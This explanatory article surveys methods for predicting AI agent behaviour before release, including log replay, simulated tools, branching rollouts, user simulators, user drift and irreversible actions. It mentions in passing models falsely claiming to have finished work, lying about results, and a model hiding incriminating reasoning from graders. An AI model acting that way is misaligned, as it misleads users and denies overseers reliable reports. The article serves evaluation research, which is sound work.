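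OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5×, equivalent to forecasting either 15 or 6.7 cases when there are really 10. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale. Some categories are a hundred times as common as others whichever model is running, which makes a high correlation easier to get. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating the old model's rates.

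The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release. After the release, but before looking at the real rates, they replaced those forecasts with ones from an improved version of the simulation. They later found two errors in the figures for the comparison methods, and correcting them made the simulation look worse. The p-value for its advantage over the existing test rose from 0.006 to 0.047, and they say this result should not count as confirmatory.

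### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the test setup differs from the real service. Let r(X → Y) be the rate of misbehaviour when model X continues conversations from model Y's deployment, and r(X) the real rate for model X. Then

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [ r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4) ] × [ r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4) ].

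The left side is the full forecast error. The first factor on the right measures the effect of using old prefixes, with the model and test setup held fixed. The second measures the effect of the test setup, with the model and the source of the conversations held fixed. If old prefixes doubled the rate and the test setup halved it, the forecast would be exactly right, but only because the two errors cancelled.

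The test setup caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect setup, the largest error would have been about 2.5×. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test responses and the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the median error from the setup was 1.2×. But the simulation software had changed so much that OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

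The prefix factor also gives some evidence about how users react to a new model. GPT-5.4's own conversations include users' replies to its earlier messages, while the old prefixes contain replies to GPT-5.2. The prefix factor was fairly small, so the change in users' messages probably had a limited effect on these 20 rates. But the real data came from the second and third weeks after release, and the two models were similar. Williams and colleagues warn against applying the result to a model with substantially new abilities or tools.

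### How rare a failure the method can find

A re-run has a major advantage over the live trials of account closures, because it locks nobody out. The owner can re-run as many old tickets as the log holds and the budget allows. But a rare failure may still not appear. If it occurs in a share p of responses, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent re-runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For small p, a 95% chance takes about 3/p re-runs.

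| True rate | Chance of seeing it in 100,000 re-runs | Chance in 1 million | Re-runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10% | 63% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 10% | 30 million |

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A service with 10 million conversations a day would see a failure at that rate about 50 times a day.

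One sighting is also too little to estimate a rate or to recognise a new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds and found none. They assumed that the audit would notice any behaviour that occurred at least ten times. Because counts vary by chance, they put the threshold for reliably reaching ten at about 20 expected cases, or 2.9 per 100,000 conversations. The evidence that the audit is sensitive enough is a single example, calculator hacking, which was fairly common and which the audit would have found in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before that model's release.

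Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample conversations likely to cause failures, then correct for this with importance weights. If messages from angry customers are 1% of all messages but half of the re-runs, each of those re-runs gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. Rare failures then take fewer re-runs to measure, as long as some old prefixes trigger them. Oversampling doesn't help if the failure requires a situation that has never occurred, such as a customer asking the agent to use a tool that the old agent didn't have.

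### Public conversations instead of private logs

Researchers outside a company usually can't see its logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to share their chats.

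Williams and colleagues report that forecasts based on WildChat had an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were still informative, as they correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%.

It did much worse for the six categories most closely related to tools and long tasks, such as the model claiming to have finished work it hadn't done. Errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they contained few of the situations where such failures occur. An outside auditor could therefore use WildChat for ordinary chat, but would learn much less from it about an agent that handles refunds and accounts.

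### When the new model uses tools

An agent often needs information from outside the conversation before it can respond. If the new service agent looks up an order that the old agent never checked, the log doesn't contain the result, and the order database has probably changed since. Rebuilding the old database may be impossible. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live database could cause the damage that the owner wants to predict.

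Williams and colleagues instead had a language model, GPT-5.4, write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. The simulator could use four sources:

- the original run, so that it could repeat a logged result when the new model made the same request
- a copy of the code from that time, on which it could run some commands for real
- a database of past tool requests and responses
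- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, a judge model compared two continuations of the same task, one real and one simulated, and chose which it thought was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the four sources and 49.5% of the time with all four, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

A simulated response can look real and still be wrong. Suppose the new service agent checks for open orders before it closes an account, and 5% of the customers concerned have one. A simulator that always returned "no open orders" would be right for the other 95%. Even a judge who knew this could tell the real run from the simulated one only when the real run showed an open order, and would otherwise have to guess. The judge would therefore mistake the simulated run for the real one 47.5% of the time. But the simulation would contain no case in which the agent closed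 the account of a customer who was waiting for a parcel, which may be the failure the owner most wants to measure.

The simulator could return an open order for a random 5% of customers. It would be wrong about many individuals but could still give the right average, as long as it adjusted that probability for everything in the conversation that makes an open order more likely. For example, if a customer asks where her parcel is, she probably has an open order. For requests that appear nowhere in the log, the simulator has to use guessed probabilities unless it can run the command on the copied code or look up the answer.

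The judge's score is weak evidence about such requests because the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4 and may make the same mistakes. Williams and colleagues also note that the original run is less useful when the new model takes a very different path, which is when the owner most needs the simulator.

Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a better check. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own coding tasks with simulated tools, OpenAI found that the rates matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". That supports trusting the simulator for a model that behaves much like the one in the log.

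OpenAI still uses such simulations. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes one with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. Williams and colleagues' graders read a model's written reasoning to look for misaligned behaviour. If the graders for Astra did too, some of the fall in flags could be because its misbehaviour was harder to detect.

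### After the first new response

Deployment Simulation discards everything in the log after the prefix, but other evaluations keep it. For example, some systems switch between language models during a task to save money, and their developers often test a switch by looking up logged results. This assumes that those results would still apply after the switch.

Gonuguntla tested this assumption in a pilot on software bugs, using a method called *branching rollouts*. After one model had worked on a bug alone, Gonuguntla replayed its recorded commands in a fresh copy of the software environment, stopping 30% or 70% of the way through the run. From each point, a different model took over in one branch, and the original model continued in another as a control. The two models had 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, and the pilot included about 900 runs.

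The control matters because a model may produce different output when re-run, even if it is set to always choose the most likely text. The table shows how much of the rest of the run changed, measured by the number of edits needed to turn the logged list of commands into the new one.

| Switch | Point in the run | Original model continues | Different model continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 67% | 94% |
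| Small to large | 70% | 49% | 75% |
| Large to small | 30% | 23% | 90% |
| Large to small | 70% | 16% | 61% |

After the switch, 61% to 94% of the later actions changed, but some would have changed anyway. The effect is clearest for switches from the large model to the small one, because the large model came closer to repeating its own actions. The measure also counts two commands as different if their text differs at all, even when they do the same thing, so some changes may have made no practical difference.

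Gonuguntla also tested *log stitching*, which predicts the result of a switch from the new model's own separate run on the same bug. The predictions matched the real outcome in 97% to 100% of cases, but only because nearly every run failed. Log stitching was wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the real outcome was a success. It missed three successes and predicted two that didn't happen. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five.

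Five cases are too few to estimate how often log stitching fails. The models fixed at most 3% of the bugs when working alone. Stronger models would succeed more often, so their logged results might be more informative. The evidence that runs diverge is firmer, because a switch changed more of the run than the control did in every set of runs and at both points.

These results are compatible with OpenAI's fairly accurate forecasts. In Deployment Simulation, the new model responds once to a real past conversation, and a grader scores that response. Log stitching has to predict every later step, and most of those steps depend on what the new model did earlier. An average can also stay the same when individual runs change completely. For example, two agents might use different commands to look for a bug and still lie about the result equally often.

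Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. That is plausible for misbehaviour that a grader can see in one response, but it is little evidence of whether a ticket ends well after ten messages. The coding tasks are a borderline case, because one response can involve hundreds of tool requests. Later requests depend on the results of earlier ones, so the simulator's mistakes can affect the rest of the run.

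### What branching can show

Branching can show two potential outcomes of the same situation, which a log can't do. Like the room in Holland's light-switch example, a software environment can be returned to its earlier state. The analyst can restore the same files twice, run a different command each time and compare the results. This works even if the old model never tried either command, so it doesn't require support in the logs.

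The model's later choices vary by chance, so one pair of runs is not enough to estimate an action's effect. *ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore compares each new action with a placebo, which repeats the original action at the same point and lets the agent continue from there. If a corrected command leads to success in 6 of 10 continuations and the original command in 4 of 10, the correction raises the success rate by an estimated 0.2. Without the placebo, an analyst might credit the correction with all six successes.

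Running the alternatives can be much more accurate than predicting their results. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied teams of language models that solve problems by writing messages to each other. They replaced one message with several alternatives, let the team finish each time and ranked the alternatives by the results. With four continuations per alternative, the rankings correlated at 0.69 with a reference based on 16 continuations. Two such references correlated at only 0.73 with each other, so 0.69 is close to the best possible. A model trained to predict the results from the same runs reached 0.29.

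Chen and colleagues also explain when a restarted run is a fair substitute for the original. Everything that affects what happens next must be either recorded and restored or drawn again from the right probabilities. Their teams meet this condition because the models receive only recorded text. If something unrecorded also affects the run, a restart is not guaranteed to be a fair substitute.

An analyst can partly check the restoration. In Gonuguntla's study, all but one of 11,702 repeated commands returned the same status code as before. The code shows whether a command succeeded, but two successful commands can produce different output. *ReplayRCA* uses a stricter test and tries the new action only after every observation has matched the record byte for byte. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) restarts recorded conversations but does not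 report how it restores the earlier state or how closely the restored run matches the original.

### What cannot be forked

*ReplayRCA* works only in environments that respond to the same actions in the same way every time. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses branches to train coding agents, similarly depends on being able to restore the code. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) adds that researchers can normally fork a physical setting only after building a digital representation of it. Anything they leave out is missing from every branch. The paper also warns that a fork alone doesn't prove cause and effect, because the study also needs repeated runs and suitable controls.

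The owner of the service agent could restore a copy of the customer database as it was when a ticket arrived, then run one branch where the agent closes the account and another where it offers a refund. The owner would see whether closing the account cancelled an open order in the copy or blocked a refund that was already due. Any call to the bank's real payment system would have to be blocked or simulated, because restoring the database wouldn't reverse a payment. Each branch would stop at the agent's message to the customer unless a program simulated her replies, because the owner can't undo her having read a message.

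## Simulating how other people react

To continue a branch past the agent's message, the owner needs something to write the customer's replies. A *user simulator* is a program, now usually a language model, that plays the human in an evaluation. The owner gives it a short description of a customer and her complaint, and it talks to the new agent. It will respond to an account closure even though no customer in the log faced one, so it can fill the empty Y(close) column. The usefulness of that column depends on whether real customers would react the same way.

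### Simulated and real customers on the same tasks

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated customers with real people on τ-bench, a public set of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent uses tools to change a database, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the right state. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 tasks, then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The main experiments used GPT-5.2 as the agent.

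Each simulator's score, from 0 to 100, is the average of six comparisons with people. Four concern behaviour, one the agent's success rate, and one the customer's ratings of the agent afterwards. For each habit, such as politeness, the score is twice the smaller rate divided by the sum of the simulator's rate and people's rate. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%, which gives 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 48%. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

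Short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Simulators tended to give a name, an email address and an order number at once, while a person might write only that she needs help with a return. When a conversation went badly, people were more likely to complain, while many simulators politely tried something else. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in tasks such as planning a trip. Its 146 participants mostly worked step by step, while simulators more often asked for a complete plan at the start. The two groups had different sets of tasks and partly different assistants, which may explain some of the difference.

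A simulated customer who volunteers everything and never loses patience is easy to serve. In τ-bench, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human-like behaviour than it did with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions, not to realism.

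These rates rely on the program's check of the database, but participants often judged the outcome differently. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those it had marked as successes. An owner who cares about satisfied customers would therefore also need the participants' judgments.

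The researchers tried to fix this by telling the simulator how people behave. In a test with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Whether simulators flatter the agent

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person completed four of 18 shop tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. They also ran all 115 shop tasks with the same agent and four different simulators. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. That gap of about 9 points could easily be larger than the difference between an old and a new version of the agent.

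The table shows results for participants aged 18 to 34. The gap is the average absolute difference between the success rates with people and with the simulator, across six levels of task difficulty.

| Participants | Gap, in points | Success rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
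| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American dialects was, and it grew with age. Among Americans over 55, the agent succeeded with 52.1% of Standard American English speakers and 33.4% of African American Vernacular English speakers, a difference that a single simulated customer can't show.

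The two studies seem to differ in the direction of the error. Most of the simulators in the first study overestimated the agent's performance. In the second, the simulator underestimated it on the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with the simulator but did with 30.8% of Americans. On moderately hard tasks, the simulator overestimated it, with a success rate of 60% compared with 39.0% with Americans.

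The way Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks explains part of this. They ran each task five times with a simulator and grouped the tasks by the number of successes. On a task with a true success rate of 20%, the agent will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so some tasks in the zero group were probably there by bad luck, and any new set of customers would have improved on zero. Luck doesn't explain the result for moderate tasks. The average shop task had a success rate of about 68% with this simulator, so a second set of runs would probably have raised that group's rate slightly, not lowered it to 39.0%.

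The 18 tasks included three at each level of simulated success from 0% to 100%, so the simulator's average was 50%. The average for Americans was 45.2%, which is lower than the simulator's, as in the first study, but by a smaller margin. For speakers of Standard American English of all ages, it was 50.6%, almost the same as the simulator's. The studies also used different agents and simulators. An owner can't correct a simulated success rate by subtracting a fixed amount, because the error depends on the task, the agent and the customer.

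Relying on a simulator can also lead the owner to fix the wrong things. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers, and judged who had caused each failure. The agent alone was to blame in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. Most of the human failures began with the customer, who might, for instance, have misunderstood something or only partly followed an instruction. An owner who studied only the simulated failures would see too little of how the agent copes with a confused customer.

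### When the treatment changes the person

Suppose the owner wants to compare a refund with an account closure. They describe the customer to the simulator as a 40-year-old woman whose parcel is late, then run the conversation twice, once with each action. This looks like an ideal experiment because the same customer receives both treatments.

But the description leaves out most of what matters about the customer, and the language model fills in the rest from the whole conversation, including the agent's message. In the model's training text, most of the accounts that shops closed may have belonged to people who cheated. So after the shop closes her account, the model may start playing her as someone who cheated.

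Suppose 10% of real customers with this complaint are cheats. A closure ends the matter for 60% of cheats, who give up, but for only 10% of honest customers. The true success rate of closures is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15. If the simulated customer is a cheat in half of the runs after a closure, the estimated rate will be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. This estimate is 20 points too high because the simulator has the wrong share of cheats, even though it reproduces each group's behavior exactly.

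Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this *user drift*. For customers who fit a given description, let x stand for everything the description leaves out. A randomised experiment measures

Σₓ E[Y | a, x] · P(x),

where a is the action and Y the outcome. The simulation measures

Σₓ E[Y | a, x] · P(x | a).

The only difference is that the mix of customers now depends on the action. The same happens in a log when an unrecorded confounder influences the choice of action. A simulated experiment can therefore behave like an observational study, even though the researcher assigned the treatments.

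To detect drift, Lin and colleagues use negative controls. After the treatment, they ask the simulated person about something it could not have changed, such as her race or citizenship. They then measure how far the answers differ between the two treatments:

TVD = ½ Σ_z | P(z | treatment 1) − P(z | treatment 2) |,

where z runs over the possible answers and TVD stands for total variation distance. It is 0 if the two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. The owner could ask each simulated customer whether she had ever made a false claim. If half say yes after a closure and a tenth after a refund, the distance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4.

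Even without drift, chance produces some distance. For a yes-or-no trait that is equally likely either way, the average distance is about 0.10 with 30 runs per treatment and about 0.25 with five. The researchers used 30 runs for each simulated person with most models, but only five with Gemini 3 Flash, so their figures for that model are harder to interpret.

Six models were tested in two kinds of experiment. In one, the simulated person read a leading statement and then answered an opinion poll question. In the other, the simulated person discussed a book or film with an agent instructed to be positive or negative about it. Most models showed substantial drift. In the film conversations, the two smallest and oldest models showed very little, perhaps because they are worse at inferring what kind of person would be in such a conversation.

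The remedy is to describe the simulated person in more detail beforehand. After both treatments, the researchers ask the simulated person for further details, such as her religion or her opinions on related subjects. They pool the answers from both treatments, pick one at random, add it to the description and run new conversations. They repeat this until the distance is small enough.

This reduced drift for many of the models, but GPT-OSS-20B hardly improved in the book and film conversations. In the poll experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the drift for several models. Questions closely related to the treatment and the outcome worked better. The estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled.

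A settled estimate may still describe the wrong population. In the closure example, half of the simulated customers are cheats after one treatment and a tenth after the other, so pooling the two groups makes 30% of them cheats. Both treatments are then tested on the same mix, but the estimated success rate of closures is 0.25, still above the true 0.15. The owner could get a better estimate by taking the share of cheats from real records, if anyone has recorded it.

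The check also depends on the choice of question. The simulated person's race and citizenship may stay constant while her honesty or patience changes, so asking about them can miss the change. Asking whether she had heard of the book before is more sensitive, but the conversation about the book may itself affect her answer.

### Testing the simulators themselves

An owner compares two policies by the difference in their scores. If a simulator overrates every policy by ten points, that difference is still right. It is wrong if the simulated people react more strongly or more weakly than real people would to what distinguishes the two policies.

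*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real users' replies with simulated ones in 1,777 conversations from WildChat. In each conversation, the assistant had clearly agreed or disagreed with something the user had said. A simulator read the same conversation and wrote its own version of the user's next message. A language model then judged whether each reply, real or simulated, disputed what the assistant had said.

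| Who replied | Pushed back after disagreement | Pushed back after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |

Luna pushed back equally often whichever side the assistant took. Opus pushed back far too often, but it reacted to disagreement at least as much as real users did. Opus's figures come from only about 200 conversations. If simulators were ranked only by how close their overall pushback rate is to that of real users, Luna would rank above Opus.

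Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. After a disagreement, it pushed back in 21% of cases when another model judged the assistant's position correct and in 49% when that model judged the position incorrect. The figures for real users were 19% and 24%. Luna even disputed opinions it was supposed to hold if they were wrong. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) describes a related problem, that simulators have more knowledge than the people they play. Suppose the service agent wrongly tells a customer that she has missed the deadline for a refund. A well-informed simulator will object, and the agent may correct itself, whereas a real customer may believe the agent and lose her money.

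Huang's evidence has limits. Nobody randomised the assistant's replies, and language models produced all the labels. After a disagreement, Luna often replied with a message like "I meant ...", and about half of these messages were a way of insisting. If a third to a half of the "I meant ..." messages are counted as pushback, the difference between Luna and real users falls from 12 points to between 5 and 8. One of two alternative judges found almost no difference.

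In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested whether simulators follow their own instructions. They ran seven simulators on 375 tasks with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796, depending on the simulator. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulator had broken one of its instructions.

The simulators' most common violation was giving information before the agent asked for it. This changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, so it hardly shows in the final score. But in successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool request as a result. An owner checking whether the agent asks for the right details would therefore credit it for questions it never had to ask. In another case, a simulator said it was turning off a phone's airplane mode but never did, and the agent still passed.

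The measures that researchers use to grade simulators also miss some faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) planted ten faults in a simulator, such as changing the customer's goal or telling the simulator to approve broken work or favour one agent. Three earlier sets of measures detected six, five and six of the ten. None detected the favouritism, although it changed the agents' ranking. Their combined scores were even higher for simulators told to accept broken work.

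A fault can also make a simulator look more realistic. The unaltered simulator's conversations ran longer than those of real users. Cutting them short brought their average length closer to the human average and improved some scores, even though the simulated users now left before inspecting the work.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose their own set of measures, which detected all ten faults. That test is lenient, because it counts a fault as detected if any one measure drops reliably. Picking out individual faulty conversations was much harder. With a threshold that let through 5% of faulty conversations, the best measure kept only 10% of the sound ones.

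The researchers also used six simulators to rank nine agents, and compared the rankings with the satisfaction of real users in separate conversations. The best simulator put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. Another simulator, which matched real users' behaviour most closely overall, got about 26 right. With so few agents, the difference could be chance, but it is a reason for the owner to check the ranking itself as well as the realism of the conversations.

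### When customers affect one another

Even a perfect simulator of one customer leaves out what she hears from others. The table of potential outcomes relies on the same isolation assumption as Bottou and colleagues' analysis of Bing's adverts. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption *interference*. If a refund for one customer changes what her neighbour expects, the neighbour's outcome depends on the actions taken on both tickets. With 1,000 tickets and two possible actions for each, a ticket could have as many as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ potential outcomes.

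Interference can also spoil an A/B test. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 customers complain each month under the old agent, and 180 would complain if everybody knew that the new one refunds every complaint. The owner assigns half the customers to each agent. Customers hear about the refunds but don't know which agent they will get, so 140 in every 1,000 complain in both halves. The test shows no difference in complaints, although switching everybody to the new agent would raise them by 80%.

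The owner could assign an agent to each city instead of each customer, so that most people who talk to each other get the same agent. This gives a fairer comparison if little news travels between cities. But twenty cities provide far less information than 20,000 customers assigned separately, and the trial has to last long enough for people to find out about the refunds.

### When people learn the rule

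In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised a similar objection to the statistical models that governments used to compare policies. The models were based on how households and firms had responded to past policies. Those responses depended on what people expected the government to do, so a new policy could change them. For example, unemployment may have fallen in the past when inflation rose. If a government deliberately keeps raising inflation, workers will come to expect higher prices and ask for higher wages, and the fall in unemployment may disappear.

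The same can happen to the success rates in the ticket log. Half of the tickets were resolved with standard replies, but some customers may have accepted a standard reply only because they didn't expect a refund. Once they learn that the agent refunds most complaints, they may refuse to settle for less. The success rate of standard replies would then fall below 0.5, even for the same complaints and wording.

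The objection may not apply to a small, brief change. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) argues that estimates from past behaviour are still of interest when a policy departs only slightly and briefly from the usual one, because the public may take a long time to notice. By that reasoning, the log is a better guide to the effects of refunding 22% of tickets for a month than to those of refunding all of them permanently.

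Some researchers have tried to simulate how people adjust to a new policy. In *LLM Economist* (2025), language models play a population of taxpayers and a planner who sets their taxes. The taxpayers periodically vote for the planner, and the paper claims that this mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules can change along with the economy. The simulated taxpayers do respond to each new tax, but this answers the critique only if they respond as real people would.

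### A generous refund rule

*Performative prediction* is the study of predictions that change what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of it. Instead of one fixed source of data, they assume that each model θ produces its own distribution of data, D(θ), once it is in use. As *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) sets out, an organisation that keeps retraining on its latest data follows the rule

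θ_next = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θ_current).

Let θ be the share of tickets that get a refund. Suppose there are 800 genuine complaints a month, plus 1,000 × θ false claims from people who only want the money. At the old share of 20%, there are 1,000 tickets a month. Each refund costs $20. Refunding a genuine complaint also saves future business, worth $50 for the most serious complaint and falling evenly to $25 for the least serious. The agent refunds the most serious complaints first. False claims imitate genuine ones, so the agent refunds both kinds at the same rate.

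The owner first assumes that next month will bring the same 1,000 tickets. The forecast profit is then

800 × (50θ − 12.5θ²) − 20θ × 1,000.

The actual profit has 800 + 1,000θ tickets in place of the 1,000.

| Share refunded | False claims | Forecast from the log | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| 40% | 400 | $6,400 | $4,800 |
| 60% | 600 | $8,400 | $3,600 |
| 80% | 800 | $9,600 | $0 |
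| 100% | 1,000 | $10,000 | −$6,000 |

Based on the log, the owner should refund everything and can expect a profit of $10,000, but doing so loses $6,000. The owner wouldn't see the problem in the success rate, because people who only want a refund are satisfied when they get one.

If the owner repeats the calculation with the new month's 1,800 tickets, the best share is 20%. That brings the false claims back down to 200, so the best share the following month is 100% again, and the policy alternates between 20% and 100% indefinitely. If the rule attracted half as many false claims, the successive choices would be 100%, 70%, 85% and about 78%, and would settle at 80%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles in this way under certain conditions, which require that the data not change too much when the model changes.

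A policy is *performatively stable* if retraining would leave it unchanged. With the original numbers, the stable policy refunds 60% of tickets, and 60% looks like the best choice in the data that policy produces. But the profit is only $3,600, the same as under the old rule. The *performatively optimal* policy is the one that does best on the data it produces, and here it refunds 40% of tickets and earns $4,800. Retraining can't find it because each round treats the current number of false claims as fixed.

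To find the optimal share, the owner has to know how claims respond to the refund rate. The old log covers only one rate, so it gives only one point on the response curve, however many tickets it holds. This is the missing-support problem again, except that the untried action is now a rule for everybody. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that performative prediction relies on smoothness assumptions, while other models start from what people want. The example used a straight line for false claims, but real ones could stay flat until a popular website publishes the trick. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes extensions in which people influence their neighbours or lose trust after inaccurate predictions.

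The owner could ask simulated customers whether they would file a claim under each rule. User drift is a danger here too, because describing a very generous refund policy may lead the model to play someone looking for free money. The owner would also have to decide how quickly news of the policy spreads and who tells whom.

### Using simulators with a human check

Simulators still have advantages. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, the simulated customer cost $0.006 to $0.18 per conversation, so ten thousand conversations would cost about $60 to $1,800, plus the cost of running the agent. The owner can give two agents the same customers, repeat the test after every change, and try account closures without locking out real customers. Simulators suit a first comparison of many agents, where large differences matter more than exact rates.

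Repeating the test with an unchanged agent is a useful first check. According to *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), the results should not change materially. The paper adds that a conversation can sound natural and still be invalid, for example because the simulator left out one of the customer's requests.

Stable results can still be consistently wrong, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend also testing agents with people. They suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. They also suggest reporting whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulators.

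The human results can also correct the simulated success rate, in the same way as the equal-weight correction for an automatic judge. Suppose the new agent resolves 78% of 10,000 simulated tickets. People then play the customers on 400 of those tickets, chosen at random. The agent resolves 64% of the 400 with people and 76% of the same 400 in simulation. The simulated rate was 12 points too high on these tickets, so subtracting 12 points from 78% gives a corrected estimate of 66%.

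If the simulated and human outcomes differ on more than about a quarter of the 400 tickets, the corrected success rate has a larger standard error than the 64% from the human outcomes alone, so the owner would do better to ignore the simulator.

Even the human check is weak for account closures, because the participants in both τ-bench studies were playing customers from written instructions and had no account or parcel to lose. A participant who reads that the agent has closed her account can go on to the next task, whereas a real customer might lose her order history and call her bank.

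## Irreversible effects outside the sandbox

If the agent closes a customer's account, she may lose her order history, and reopening the account may not restore it. Even if it does, she will remember the closure. A test that runs in a copy of the company's systems and ends with the agent's last message can miss both effects.

### What makes an effect irreversible

According to *POLAR* (2026), which presents a system for screening agents' tool requests, research on automated planning calls an action reversible if further actions can restore the earlier state. By that definition, closing an account is reversible if anybody can reopen it with everything in place. But the definition ignores how much time and money this would take. If an engineer would need three weeks to rebuild the order history, the owner probably won't have it done. An *irreversible effect* is therefore a change after which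 nobody can restore the earlier state with an acceptable amount of time and money.

Somebody has to decide in advance what counts as acceptable. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes writing this into an insurance contract. Under the contract, an action has a side effect if it changes something on an agreed list, such as payments or messages to other people, and the agent can't reverse the change on its own within stated limits on time and cost. Closing an account can therefore count as a side effect if the agent doesn't have permission to reopen it, even if a supervisor could do so in a minute.

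### Classes of agent actions

Several papers from 2026 classify agents' actions by how fully they can be undone, an idea they borrow from databases. Since the 1980s, database designers have split long transactions into steps, such as booking a flight and then a hotel, and paired each step with a compensating step, such as a cancellation. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order.

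Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes, while Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five.

| What is possible afterwards | Four-class scheme | Five-class scheme | Example for the service agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is nothing to undo | Idempotent | No effect | Looking up an order |
| Exact restoration | Reversible | Restorable | Editing a private note after saving the old version |
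| An acceptable substitute at a limited cost | Compensable | Compensable | Booking a courier who charges a cancellation fee |
| Recovery that needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | No separate class | Hard to recover | Locking a customer out of her account |
| Neither restoration nor compensation | Irreversible | Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of a record |

Waghmare and Sufi suggest that an agent take actions in the first two classes by itself, ask before taking those in the next two, and never take an irreversible action on its own authority.

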